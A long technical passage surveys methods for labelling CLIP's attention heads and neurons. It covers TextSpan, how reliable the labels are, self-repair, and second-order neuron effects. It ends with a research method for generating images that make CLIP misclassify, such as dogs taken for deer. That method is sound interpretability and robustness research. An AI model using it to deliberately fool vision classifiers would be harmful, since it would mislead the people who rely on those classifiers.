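The sentences added to the pool by hand help TextSpan describe a head in detail, but they also affect how consistent the descriptions look. The first five descriptions of L22H8 are photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X, which is possible only because the pool has many sentences about letters. If it had only one, the other four descriptions would have been about something else, and the head would have looked less specialised. Other heads can look less specialised because nobody added more sentences about the property they respond to. Gandelsman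 and colleagues accept that some heads may lack a clear description because the pool lacks the right sentences.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025), a study of bias in attention heads, points out that TextSpan relies on generic statements rather than task-specific ones. In Waterbirds, for example, a head might respond to the combination of a seabird and the sea. If the pool of statements covers coasts and birds separately but not together, the head may get a label that mentions only the coast. Researchers can add sentences about a cue that interests them, but this also makes those sentences more likely to appear in the lists of descriptions.

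*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses this dependence on the pool. It applies Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit to the heads of models that generate text, with the model's own output vocabulary as the dictionary. To find heads related to countries, it keeps only the vectors of country names, measures what fraction of each head's variance they explain, typically with 50 picks, and ranks the heads by this fraction. In the language model Mistral-7B, reversing the sign of the output of the top eight heads (0.8% of the total) noticeably lowered the model's scores on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Scores on other questions fell more gradually, and reversing randomly chosen heads had no significant effect.

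Restricting the pool to descriptions of one concept shows how much of a head's variation that concept could account for, but not which concept accounts for it best. In the invented example, "sunset" and "beach" together explain 100% of the variance of a head that mostly responds to redness, so a pool of scenery sentences would make it look like a perfect scenery head. The experiment on Mistral-7B is more convincing than the variance figures alone because it tests the chosen heads on questions inside and outside the concept.

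### The choice of images

The labels depend on the images as well as the pool. Suppose a new set of images varied less in colour, so that the first two contributions in the invented case were (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). "Red" would then have a variance of 0.125, "sunset" 0.26 and "beach" 0.5, so "beach" would come first.

Gentile and colleagues object to TextSpan partly for this reason, and propose SITH, a method that uses no images. It factors a head's matrix W_VO into pairs of directions, one that the head reads from and one that it writes to, and orders the pairs by how strongly the head passes information from the first to the second. It then describes each direction as a sum of a few concepts with non-negative weights, so "a red apple" can become "red" plus "apple". For the strongest direction of head 7 in layer 22, the concepts include "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in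 winter". TextSpan's list for the same head starts with a winter landscape and continues with spring blossom and autumn leaves, so the two methods roughly agree in this case, although only TextSpan used images.

SITH's rule for picking concepts favors those that resemble the ones already picked. Gentile and colleagues added this preference to make the descriptions easier to interpret, but it means a coherent list is partly a product of the rule. The weights also show what a head can write, not how much it does so on real photographs, which depends as well on what the head reads and how much attention it gives to each patch. For removing a background cue, how a head's output varies across the images in question matters more, which is a reason to run TextSpan on images similar to those one wants to classify.

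### Rebuilding CLIP from its descriptions

To test whether the sentences capture what the heads contribute, Gandelsman and colleagues tried to rebuild the image vector from them. They ran TextSpan on all 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L, with m ranging from 10 to 60. They then replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto the space spanned by that head's sentences, mean-ablated the remaining attention blocks and all the MLPs, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

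With 60 sentences per head, accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the unmodified model. The projection probably causes only part of the 2.48-point loss, because mean-ablating the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by 1.13 points.

The general sentences gave higher accuracy than common words or random vectors at every value of m. The class-specific pool did even better when m was small, but was about level with the general pool at m = 60. The class-specific pool had the advantages of being eight times as large and containing descriptions of the classes in the test.

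The test shows that, for each late head, 60 sentences span a space that retains nearly everything needed for ImageNet classification. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the head's output space has only about 64 dimensions. TextSpan's directions all lie within that space, so 60 of them should leave out only a few dimensions, probably ones with little variance. Almost any large and varied pool of sentences should therefore do fairly well with 60 directions. The results for small m are more informative, because there the choice of sentences makes a real difference.

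Part of the advantage over random vectors also comes from the test itself. The class descriptions are sentences too, so a space spanned by sentences is likely to preserve the image vector's dot products with those descriptions better than a space spanned by random directions, even if the spanning sentences are useless as descriptions of the head.

Most importantly, the test cannot show whether an individual label is right. Projection depends only on the space the sentences span together, and many different sets can span the same space. In the invented example, "red" and "beach" reconstruct the four contributions perfectly, and so do "sunset" and "beach". Both pairs would get the same accuracy in any reconstruction test, but they suggest different roles for the head.

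The test also differs from the way people use the labels, because it uses up to 60 sentences per head, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues' tables show the first five. Using 80,000 ImageNet images and several kinds of vision transformer, Basile and colleagues found that a head's first principal component explains on average about 50% of its variance in early layers, but only about 10% in late layers. No single direction can explain more variance than the first principal component, so five directions can explain at most five times as much. On these figures, the first five sentences account for at most about half of a late head's variance on average, and probably less. Mean-ablating the head also removes the variance those five sentences don't describe.

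TextSpan also lists sentences for a head without assigning the head a concept, as *Pruning the Paradox* (2025), a study of how interpretable CLIP's heads are, points out. Someone still has to read "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station" and decide that the head's role is location.

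## Which roles heads have, and how to check a label

Gandelsman and colleagues list the first five TextSpan descriptions for each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L. A single word, such as "colour", sums up the list for some heads but not for others.

### Roles in the last four layers

| Role | Head | Some of its first five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Geolocation | L21H11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
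| Geolocation | L22H13 | "Image taken in Thailand", "Picture taken in the Netherlands" |
| Scenes | L22H2 | "Urban subway station", "Tranquil boating on a lake" |
| Colour | L22H11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Colour | L21H9 | "Image with a purple color", "Image with a pink color" |
| Counting | L23H10 | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3" |
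| Letters | L22H8 | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| Shapes | L22H1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Textures | L23H12 or L22H0 | "Artwork with woven basket design", "Image with houndstooth patterns" |
| Animals | L22H6 | "Curious wildlife", "Majestic soaring birds", "An image with dogs" |

The texture head has two numbers because Gandelsman and colleagues print the same five descriptions under L23H12 in their main table and under L22H0 in their appendix. The appendix is probably right. *Pruning the Paradox*, which relabelled the same model's heads, labels L22H0 "Patterns" and finds that all five of its descriptions fit, while L23H12 is not among the heads with a perfect score. Anyone who relied on the main table to remove the texture head would probably remove the wrong one.

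A one-word role also loses detail. The descriptions for L21H11 and L22H13 name countries, regions and cities, while those for L22H2 name kinds of surroundings. A lake, for example, is much closer to the Waterbirds cue than Cyprus is. The "counting" head's descriptions cover written numerals as well as the number of people in a picture, and Basile and colleagues call it a "numbers" head. They call L22H11 "grayscale", which seems a better name than "colour" because four of its five descriptions are about pictures with little or no colour.

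Heads with the same number can have different roles in different trained models, even when the architecture is the same. *Pruning the Paradox* labels L22H13 "Animals" in OpenAI's ViT-L and "Locations" in OpenCLIP's.

### Heads with no single theme

The descriptions of L21H4 are "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge", "A photo with the letter R", "Dramatic skies" and "Ancient castle walls". Those of L20H12 include old film grain, a beach sunset and the number 10. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations for heads like these:

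- The head may not correspond to any coherent property.
- The text pool may lack sentences about the property the head responds to.
- Several heads may work together, so that only their combined output has a clear role.

One can test the second explanation by adding sentences to the pool and running TextSpan again, and the third by running TextSpan on the sum of two heads' contributions. For example, one head might push the image vector in a certain direction for both dogs and bridges, while another pushes it back for bridges only. Neither head has a clear role alone, but their sum responds to dogs. The first explanation is harder to establish, because there are always more sentences and combinations to try.

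A head can also have a clear theme without varying along a single direction. Basile and colleagues compared TextSpan's descriptions of each head with those for the head's first principal component. They scored the agreement as the number of standard deviations above the similarity between TextSpan's picks and the pool in general. The letters head, L22H8, scored 4.93, but L22H11 scored only 0.58, although its descriptions are just as easy to summarise.

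### Retrieving the top images

To check a label t for a head, Gandelsman and colleagues compute ⟨c_head(I), u(t)⟩ for every image I and look at the highest-scoring images. If the label is "A semicircular arch", these images should show arches. For the heads selected for the main text, the top four images match the first description. For three heads picked at random, Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the top three ImageNet validation images for each of the first ten descriptions, and report that the images match the descriptions in most cases.

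Choosing the heads at random helps avoid showing only successes, but the test covers just three heads, and the results were judged by eye, with no count of hits and misses. The test also doesn't compare these heads with others. CLIP as a whole is good at finding pictures of arches, so several heads might return arches for the same sentence.

Top images also reveal little about what a head does on ordinary ones. For example, a head's score along some direction might be 5 units higher for beaches, which make up 1% of the images, than for other pictures. The score might also vary with brightness, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Among 50,000 images, practically all the top ones will be beaches. But beaches contribute a variance of only 0.01 × 0.99 × 5² ≈ 0.25, against 1 for brightness, so brightness accounts for 80% of the variation. Mean-ablating this "beach head" would mostly remove information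 about brightness.

A better check would be to sample images from the whole range of scores, including the lowest, and ask people who don't know the label what changes along the range. The lowest scores matter because a TextSpan label describes an axis with two ends.

### Nearest neighbours and heatmaps

A second check compares a head's outputs on different images, without using text. Gandelsman and colleagues take an image I, compute ⟨c_head(I), c_head(I′)⟩ for every other image I′, and retrieve the images with the highest values. In one example, a colour head returns pictures of black-and-white objects, and the counting head returns pictures with two objects. This check uses the head's whole output, so it can reveal a property that the text pool does not cover.

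*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIP-InterpreT, a tool with this check built in. Given a photo of pandas, a colour head in OpenAI's ViT-B-16 retrieves images with similar colours, and an animal head retrieves animals. Given the Taj Mahal, a style head retrieves similar architecture, and another head retrieves structures against open sky.

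Such results can be ambiguous. If a panda's nearest neighbours are also pandas, they fit the labels colour, animal and texture equally well. Comparing heads on the same image is more informative than looking at one head's neighbours. The dot product also includes the head's average contribution μ, so an image whose contribution points strongly along μ gets a higher score for every query image, whatever the two images have in common. Subtracting μ first would fix this and also match what TextSpan describes.

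The third check is the heatmap for a single head. Gandelsman and colleagues draw one map for the description that best matches the head's output and another for the worst match. For a direction labelled as an isosceles triangle, the regions with triangles contribute most. Madasu and colleagues show a weather head in ViT-B-16 whose maps cover flowers, a tornado, and the sun for the text "Hot Summer".

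These heatmaps can expose a wrong label, for instance if those for a "triangle" head highlighted the sky. They work less well for properties with no specific location in the image, such as season, colour scheme or the number of people. A heatmap that highlights the named object is also weak evidence that the head has a special role, because CLIP's heatmaps usually do so even when all heads are added together. Stronger evidence would be a weather head whose heatmaps were accurate for weather but poor for, say, clothing.

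### Running the labels again on other data

A second run should at least give a head a similar label. Basile and colleagues applied TextSpan to the same OpenCLIP model with the same pool. L22H8 got the same five letters in a slightly different order. L21H11 kept three of its five sentences, and the two new ones were also places (Ontario and the Scottish highlands). L20H8 kept only one, and its new list includes both Norway and "A skirt". The repeat supports the roles given to L22H8 and L21H11 and casts some doubt on any role for L20H8. Because it used the same model and pool, it is less independent than it may seem from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which mentions Basile and colleagues as also reporting letter-reading heads in late layers.

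Basile and colleagues also compared each head's output on ImageNet with its output on 13 other sets of images, one of them random noise. For each head and dataset they computed the principal components, matched them to the ImageNet components by cosine similarity, weighted the matches by how much each component varies, and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. In early layers the heads behaved almost identically on most datasets. In the last layers only a few heads per dataset stood out, and some were the ones their labels would suggest:

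- L22H11, the grayscale head, behaved very differently on ImageNet and on a collection of grayscale drawings of the same classes.
- L23H10, the numbers head, was highly active on both MNIST and SVHN, two datasets of digits.
- L22H7, the seasons head, stood out on several datasets with outdoor scenes, most of all on satellite images.

These comparisons use a head's output over whole datasets instead of a few top images, and the noise images act as a control. L23H1 was also active on both sets of digits, but it responded to noise too, so Basile and colleagues don't treat it as specific to numbers. However, they looked up the heads' descriptions only after finding which heads stood out. It would be more convincing to predict from the labels which heads should change on a new dataset, and then count how many do.

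### Scoring how coherent the labels are

Madasu and colleagues were the first to try to quantify the roles of heads. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models, three from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP. They labelled five heads by hand, then had ChatGPT label the rest using those five as examples in its prompt (in-context learning). They then defined two scores.

The entanglement score measures how often, on average, heads share a label with other heads. It is zero if every head has its own label, and lower is better. The association score is the proportion of heads for which at least three of the five descriptions fit the label, as judged by hand, and higher is better.

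*Pruning the Paradox*, a follow-up by three of the same researchers, replaced the hand judgement with the Concept Consistency Score. This is the number of a head's five descriptions that fit its label, where a description counts only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet all agree that it fits. The last column below adds up the published shares of heads that scored 3, 4 or 5:

| Model | Entanglement (2024) | Association: at least 3 of 5 fit (2024) | All 5 fit (2025) | At least 3 of 5 fit (2025) |
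|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.167 | 0.750 |
| ViT-B-32, OpenCLIP | 0.520 | 0.145 | 0.229 | 0.626 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.208 | 0.792 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenCLIP | 0.541 | 0.166 | 0.271 | 0.771 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 | 0.250 | 0.657 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenCLIP | 0.343 | 0.562 | 0.328 | 0.844 |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to interpret. Both ViT-L models have lower entanglement and higher association than the smaller ones, and within each developer's models, the share of heads whose five descriptions are all consistent rises with size. Their text also says that OpenAI's larger model is more entangled than its smaller ones, but this contradicts their own table.

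This finding is less secure than it looks. The second and fourth columns of scores use the same threshold for the same six models, yet the share for OpenCLIP's ViT-B-16 is 17% in the earlier column and 77% in the later one. The later scores required three judges to agree, which should, if anything, have made them lower. OpenAI's ViT-L also ranks first among OpenAI's three models in the earlier scores and last in the later ones. The scores evidently depend a lot on who assigns the labels and who judges the fit. Some labels also changed. L10H5 in OpenAI's ViT-B-16 was an "animals" head in 2024 and a "Subjects" head in 2025.

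A vague label can also get a perfect score. *Pruning the Paradox* gives L23H9 in OpenCLIP's ViT-L five out of five under the label "Descriptive". For this head, Gandelsman and colleagues list descriptions of a cathedral, a close-up of a reptile, a seagull, a clover and space exploration. Nearly any sentence fits "Descriptive". Four of the 21 perfect heads in this model have labels of that kind, and if they are not counted as perfect, the share of heads with a perfect score falls from 33% to 27%.

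One of the researchers rated 100 descriptions from three of the models to check the automatic judges. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.81 and 0.83. This supports using language models to decide whether a sentence fits a label. It doesn't show whether the head responds to what the label names, because none of these scores involves looking at an image.

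Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, avoid asking a language model for labels. They collected TextSpan descriptions for the last four layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-B-16, turned them into vectors with a separate sentence encoder, and let a clustering algorithm group them. It found 12 groups, including location, text, animals and emotion, from which they kept colour, shape, texture, object and location. If p_j is the fraction of a head's descriptions closest to group j, its Concept Entropy is

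H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j

If all five of a head's descriptions fall into one group, its entropy is 0. A split of 3, 1 and 1 gives 1.37, and five different groups give 2.32. Low-entropy heads are "attribute heads", high-entropy ones are "generalization heads", and the rest are mixed. Labelling an incoherent list "descriptive" would not lower its entropy, since the sentences would still fall into different groups. Three of the roles also match those in *Pruning the Paradox*, which independently labels the corresponding heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-B-16 as location, colour and object heads.

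Ma and colleagues used these roles to adapt CLIP to new tasks from 16 training images per class. They added learned tokens for the five attributes and let each attribute head read only the token for its own attribute, while generalization heads could read none. Across 11 datasets, the combined score for accuracy on trained and new classes was 82.72, compared with 80.68 when all late heads were blocked from reading the tokens and 80.93 when none were. The roles may therefore be useful, but the gain could also come from blocking some heads and not others, regardless of their roles. Neither comparison tests this by shuffling the same restrictions among the heads.

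*Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) scores heads without using text. It measures how well the attention that patches receive in a head separates the main object from the background. A head scores 0.5 if it doesn't distinguish them and 1 if it separates them perfectly, whichever of the two receives more attention. The average was 0.606 for an encoder in which every patch can attend to every other, and 0.577 for a matched encoder that restricts attention to chunks of the image. Both averages are close to 0.5, so the typical head in these encoders is far from a pure background head. These encoders are not CLIP models, but applying the measure to CLIP's location heads would be a useful check for Waterbirds, since it uses neither TextSpan nor a text pool.

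### Removing heads to test their labels

If a head's label is right, removing the head should lower accuracy on tasks that need the labelled property and have little effect on others. *Pruning the Paradox* tested this by setting the attention weights of chosen heads to zero. In ViT-B-16, removing the location heads lowered accuracy on Country-211, where the task is to name the country a photo comes from, from 22.81% to 14.09%. Removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of objects, also followed the expected pattern, but the differences were small. Removing the object heads from ViT-B-32 lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 86.02%, while removing the location heads lowered it to 87.02% and removing the colour heads to 87.22%.

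The same study reports that heads with perfect consistency scores matter more in general than heads with scores of 0 or 1. This held for all six models on CIFAR-100 and a food dataset, but for only three of the six on CIFAR-10. The two groups also differ in size. OpenCLIP's ViT-L has 21 perfect heads and 3 low-scoring ones, so removing the perfect ones should do more damage anyway.

A comparison with equal numbers of random heads also favoured the consistent heads, though layer may explain part of the difference. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, six of the ten perfect heads are in the last layer, where direct effects are large, while ten random heads from the rest would include fewer than two from that layer on average. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile and colleagues controlled for layer by selecting 16 or 32 heads in the language model of LLaVA, which answers questions about images, and comparing them with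 random heads drawn in the same numbers from each layer. Intervening on the selected heads still disrupted image classification significantly. Datasets with related content also tended to share selected heads.

### What "a head for location" means

Calling L21H11 a location head means that differences in its output between images mostly follow where the pictures were taken. The label is approximate, since the first five descriptions usually leave much of a late head's variance unexplained, and it does not describe the other 63 late heads.

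Suppose each head's output has a total variance of 5, and location accounts for 4 of that in one head and 0.4 in each of ten others. Only the first head would get a location label, because location makes up 80% of its variance but only 8% of the variance in each of the others. Yet the ten unlabelled heads together would have as much variance from location as the labelled one. If their contributions point in similar directions, they could affect the image vector even more than the labelled head.

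Many heads share the label "Locations". *Pruning the Paradox* gives it to at least ten of the 64 late heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L, counting only those with a consistency score of 3 or 5. In OpenAI's ViT-L, nine of the 16 heads with a perfect score have it. Heads with other labels can also carry information about location. A colour head that responds to green will partly separate forests from the sea, and a seasons head will partly separate Norway from Thailand.

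The Country-211 result supports the same conclusion. With its location heads removed, ViT-B-16 still named the right country for 14.09% of photos, about 30 times the 0.47% expected from guessing among 211 countries.

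## Labelling neurons through the heads that read them

Researchers labelled CLIP's neurons before they labelled its heads. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNets, where each channel counts as a neuron. For each neuron, they examined the photographs that activated it most, synthetic images optimised to activate it, and the English words that activated it most when printed as pictures. Some neurons respond to one subject in many forms. A Spider-Man neuron, for instance, responds to photos of people in the costume, comic drawings and the written word "spider". In a sample of 50 neurons, the researchers judged 76% to be interpretable, 6% uninterpretable and 18% polysemantic, meaning that these neurons responded to several unrelated concepts. Not every concept has its own neuron. OpenAI's summary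 of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photo comes from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron.

Labels of this kind describe the images that activate a neuron, but removing a cue requires knowing what the neuron adds to the image vector. A head's direct contribution shows what the head adds, but a neuron's direct contribution hardly varies from image to image. Removing the neuron and rerunning the later layers would also capture its indirect effect, but later components can compensate for the loss and hide that effect, which is known as self-repair.

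### Self-repair

Most of the evidence on self-repair comes from language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on a different prompt, and measured the change in the logit (the score before it is converted into a probability) of the word that the intact model ranked first. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect, although removing a layer should lower it by at least that much, and by more if the damage spreads. A later attention layer often added more to the word's logit than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top word's logit, lowered it less. For the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

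Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct word's logit after removing the head, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so that the prediction improved without the head.

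Rushing and Nanda trace part of self-repair, possibly 30%, to the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the vector in the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. This rescaling should rarely change which class CLIP chooses, but self-repair by later heads and MLPs could.

Whether later components really "repair" anything is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components which seem to step in after an ablation were already working against the removed signal beforehand. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They varied the true-or-false signal in these neurons in steps, from λ = 1 (intact) through λ = 0 (no signal) to λ = −1 (reversed), and measured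 how much a later component r supported the right answer:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

Here own_r is the part of the component's support that does not depend on the varied signal, and the slope γ_r is fixed. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the signal and its opposition shrinks as the signal shrinks. No backup has switched on when this happens, although the effect looks like compensation. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well.

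Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues have narrower evidence than Rushing and Nanda. They studied one kind of question and one known circuit in GPT-2 Small, and they picked the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity. Nobody has yet shown that CLIP contains such counterweights, but the idea helps clarify what different ablations measure.

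Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the margin in favour of the right class, a later component responds to it by adding −2, and everything else adds 1. The margin is 2. If we remove the neuron and rerun the later layers, the later component adds 0 and the margin becomes 1. The answer is still right, so the neuron looks fairly unimportant. If we subtract only the neuron's 3 and leave everything else in place, the margin becomes −1 and the answer is wrong. Rerunning the layers shows what the network would do without the neuron, but subtracting measures what the neuron contributed to this image's vector, which is closer to what a label should describe.

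Another reason removing a neuron reveals little, according to Gandelsman and colleagues, is that many of CLIP's neurons encode the same concept. After one is removed, the others still supply that concept, even if their outputs don't change.

### The second-order effect

In their 2024 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measure a neuron's contribution along one kind of path, from the neuron to a later attention head and then straight to the image vector. They call this contribution the neuron's second-order effect.

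Neuron n in layer l has an activation p(i, l, n) at each position i, which is a single number. It also has a fixed output vector w(l, n), which is a column of the MLP's output matrix. The neuron adds the product p(i, l, n) · w(l, n) to the residual stream at position i. That product stays in the running total, so it is one of the terms in the vector z(i, l′) that a head in a later layer l′ reads. Since a head applies a matrix to what it reads, its output splits into one part for each term. The part that comes from this neuron is

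α(i, l′, h) · W_VO(l′, h) · p(i, l, n) · w(l, n)

We can multiply this by P to reach the joint space, add up over all positions, heads and later layers, and group the numbers and the vectors:

φ(l, n) = Σ_{l′ > l} Σ_h Σ_i [α(i, l′, h) · p(i, l, n)] · [P · W_VO(l′, h) · w(l, n)]

The first bracket is the neuron's activation weighted by the class token's attention to that position. This number depends on the image. The second bracket is a vector in the joint image-text space and depends only on the trained weights. Layer normalisation, handled as it was for heads, changes the lengths of these vectors but not their directions.

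Each later head therefore gives the neuron one fixed direction in which it can move the image vector. ViT-B-32 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a neuron in layer 9 has 24 such directions, one for each head in layers 10 and 11. The image determines how far the neuron moves the vector along each direction.

For an invented case, take a neuron that only two heads read, in a joint space with two dimensions. Its fixed vectors are (0.3, 0.1) through head A and (0, 0.2) through head B. In one image the neuron has an activation of 2 on a single patch, which gets a weight of 0.5 from head A and 0.1 from head B. The second-order effect is

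2 × 0.5 × (0.3, 0.1) + 2 × 0.1 × (0, 0.2) = (0.30, 0.14)

In another image the activation is 1 and both heads give the patch a weight of 0.5, so the effect is (0.15, 0.05) + (0, 0.10) = (0.15, 0.15). The effects in the two images point in different directions, at about 25 and 45 degrees from the first axis, because the ratio of the two heads' weights on the patch differs. If this happened often, no single vector could represent the neuron, and a single list of words couldn't describe it.

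### Tests on ViT-B-32

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the second-order effects in OpenAI's ViT-B-32 by mean-ablating them for all the neurons in a layer at once and measuring zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They computed the means from about 5,000 training images. Accuracy fell most when they ablated the effects of neurons in layers 8 to 10. These layers come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects (9 to 11), which is expected if the late heads mostly pass on what slightly earlier neurons computed. In a ViT-L model, the largest drop in accuracy was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers.

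Ablating each neuron's effect on all images except those where it was large hardly changed the accuracy, but ablating it only on the 100 images where it was largest lowered the accuracy significantly. Each neuron thus has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. A layer of ViT-B-32 has 3,072 neurons, so about 60 neurons per layer could still matter for a typical image.

The next test was whether one direction per neuron is enough. For each neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues took the images where its effect was largest and computed the first principal component r of those effects. They then replaced the effect on every image with

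φ(I) ≈ x(I) · r + b

where b is the neuron's average effect and x(I) measures how far the effect on image I extends along r. Doing this for all neurons in a layer cost almost no accuracy. In layer 9, however, the first principal component explained only 48.2% of the variance. Either the rest has little to do with telling ImageNet classes apart, or the errors for different neurons largely cancel. So r is a good summary of what a neuron does for ImageNet, but perhaps not for every task.

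The same layer provides a comparison with the ordinary kind of ablation, in which one replaces the neurons' activations with their means and runs the later layers again:

| Effect measured in layer 9 | Accuracy after mean-ablation | Variance explained by first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect (later layers run again) | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Radford and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 63% for the intact model, so removing a whole layer of neurons lowered accuracy by only about 11 points when the later layers could respond. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the small loss to self-repair. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show that 29.6% is a more accurate measure of the layer's importance. If later components offset part of what layer 9 does, subtracting only its second-order effects leaves them with nothing to offset, as in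 the example with the margin of −1, and so overstates the damage. The variance figures are a better argument for the method, because an effect that varies mostly along one direction is much easier to describe in words than one that varies along many.

### Describing a neuron in words

Once a neuron has a single direction r, the task is to write r as a weighted sum of a few sentence vectors. Gandelsman and colleagues use orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard greedy algorithm related to TextSpan. TextSpan looks for sentences that fit a head's outputs on many images, whereas here there is only one vector to fit. Each round has three steps:

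1. Find the text whose vector has the largest dot product, positive or negative, with whatever remains of r.
2. Recompute the weights of all the texts picked so far, so that their weighted sum comes as close to r as possible.
3. Subtract that sum from r, and start the next round with the remainder.

After m rounds, r ≈ γ_1·u(t_1) + … + γ_m·u(t_m). A weight can be negative, which means the neuron's direction points away from that text.

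The texts came from three pools: the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. To test the labels, the researchers replaced each neuron's direction with its weighted sum of m texts, for m between 4 and 128, and measured accuracy again. At m = 128, accuracy came close to that of the intact model. Image descriptions did better than single words when m was small, but the advantage disappeared as m grew.

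As with the reconstruction test for heads, this result is only weak evidence that the words are good labels. ViT-B-32's joint space has 512 dimensions, and 128 texts chosen from a pool of nearly 30,000 and freely weighted can probably approximate many vectors in it, including ones that match nothing a person would recognise. Repeating the test with a pool of random vectors, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for heads, would show how much of the accuracy comes from this flexibility.

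The table gives some of the top four texts for four neurons in layer 9. A minus sign marks a negative weight:

| Neuron | From the image descriptions | From the common words |
|---|---|---|
| #4 | falling snowflakes, a person in extreme weather, − a bucket on a construction site | "snowy", "frost", "closings", "advent" |
| #391 | a wooden sled, a wooden cutting board, beach accessories | "woodworking", − "swelling", "cedar", "heirloom" |
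| #2137 | a lime garnish, sweets in glass containers, a melting popsicle | "refreshments", "gelatin", "sour", "cosmopolitan" |
| #2914 | a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a Bullmastiff's neck folds | "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus", "cabriolet" |

Neuron #4 is mostly about snow, and both pools lead to that theme, with "closings" and "advent" making sense as winter words. Neuron #2914 is polysemantic, and the images on which it has the largest effect include both cars and boats. A broader label such as "luxury" would cover the limousine, the yacht and perhaps the suit, but hardly the dog's neck. Gandelsman and colleagues note that the top 50 images contain further concepts that the first four texts miss.

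The signs of the weights can flip between the two text pools. For neuron #974, "runners" and "races" have positive weights in the word list and "dolphin" has a negative one. In the list of image descriptions, a photograph of a race has a negative weight and a silhouette of a hammerhead shark has a positive one. Both lists evidently reflect an axis connected with racing and sea animals, but with the ends swapped. A principal component has no preferred sign, so the direction was probably reversed in one of the runs. Opposite signs within a list therefore mean that two texts lie at opposite ends of the axis, and one has to look at images to find out which end goes with a high activation.

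These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Goh and colleagues, who found most of their neurons interpretable, because the two groups studied different architectures and asked different questions. Goh and colleagues looked at what activates a neuron, while the second-order effect measures how the neuron changes the image vector. A neuron could respond to one subject and still move the vector towards several.

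### Generating misleading images

If one neuron pushes CLIP's output towards both cars and boats, objects that activate it might push CLIP towards a class that isn't in the picture. In 2021, OpenAI described a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Adding that string to a picture of a dog could make the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. Gandelsman and colleagues automated the search for such overlaps.

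For a pair of classes, such as dog and deer, the researchers took the difference between the two sentence vectors and picked the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions aligned most closely with it. They scored each of the 30,000 common words by adding up its weights in these neurons' descriptions, each multiplied by how strongly the neuron favours the wrong class, here deer. After filtering out synonyms of that class, they gave the top 25 words to the language model LLaMA3, which wrote short scene descriptions that combined a dog with as many of the things named by those words as possible. An image generator turned these into 100 pictures, and the researchers removed by hand any that showed the wrong class or failed to show the right one. They ran the procedure three times.

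They compared this with three other ways of choosing words. One used 100 random neurons, one used descriptions of the neurons' indirect effects, and one ignored neurons and took the words whose vectors were most similar to the difference between the classes. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP misclassified:

| True class → wrong class | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
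|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

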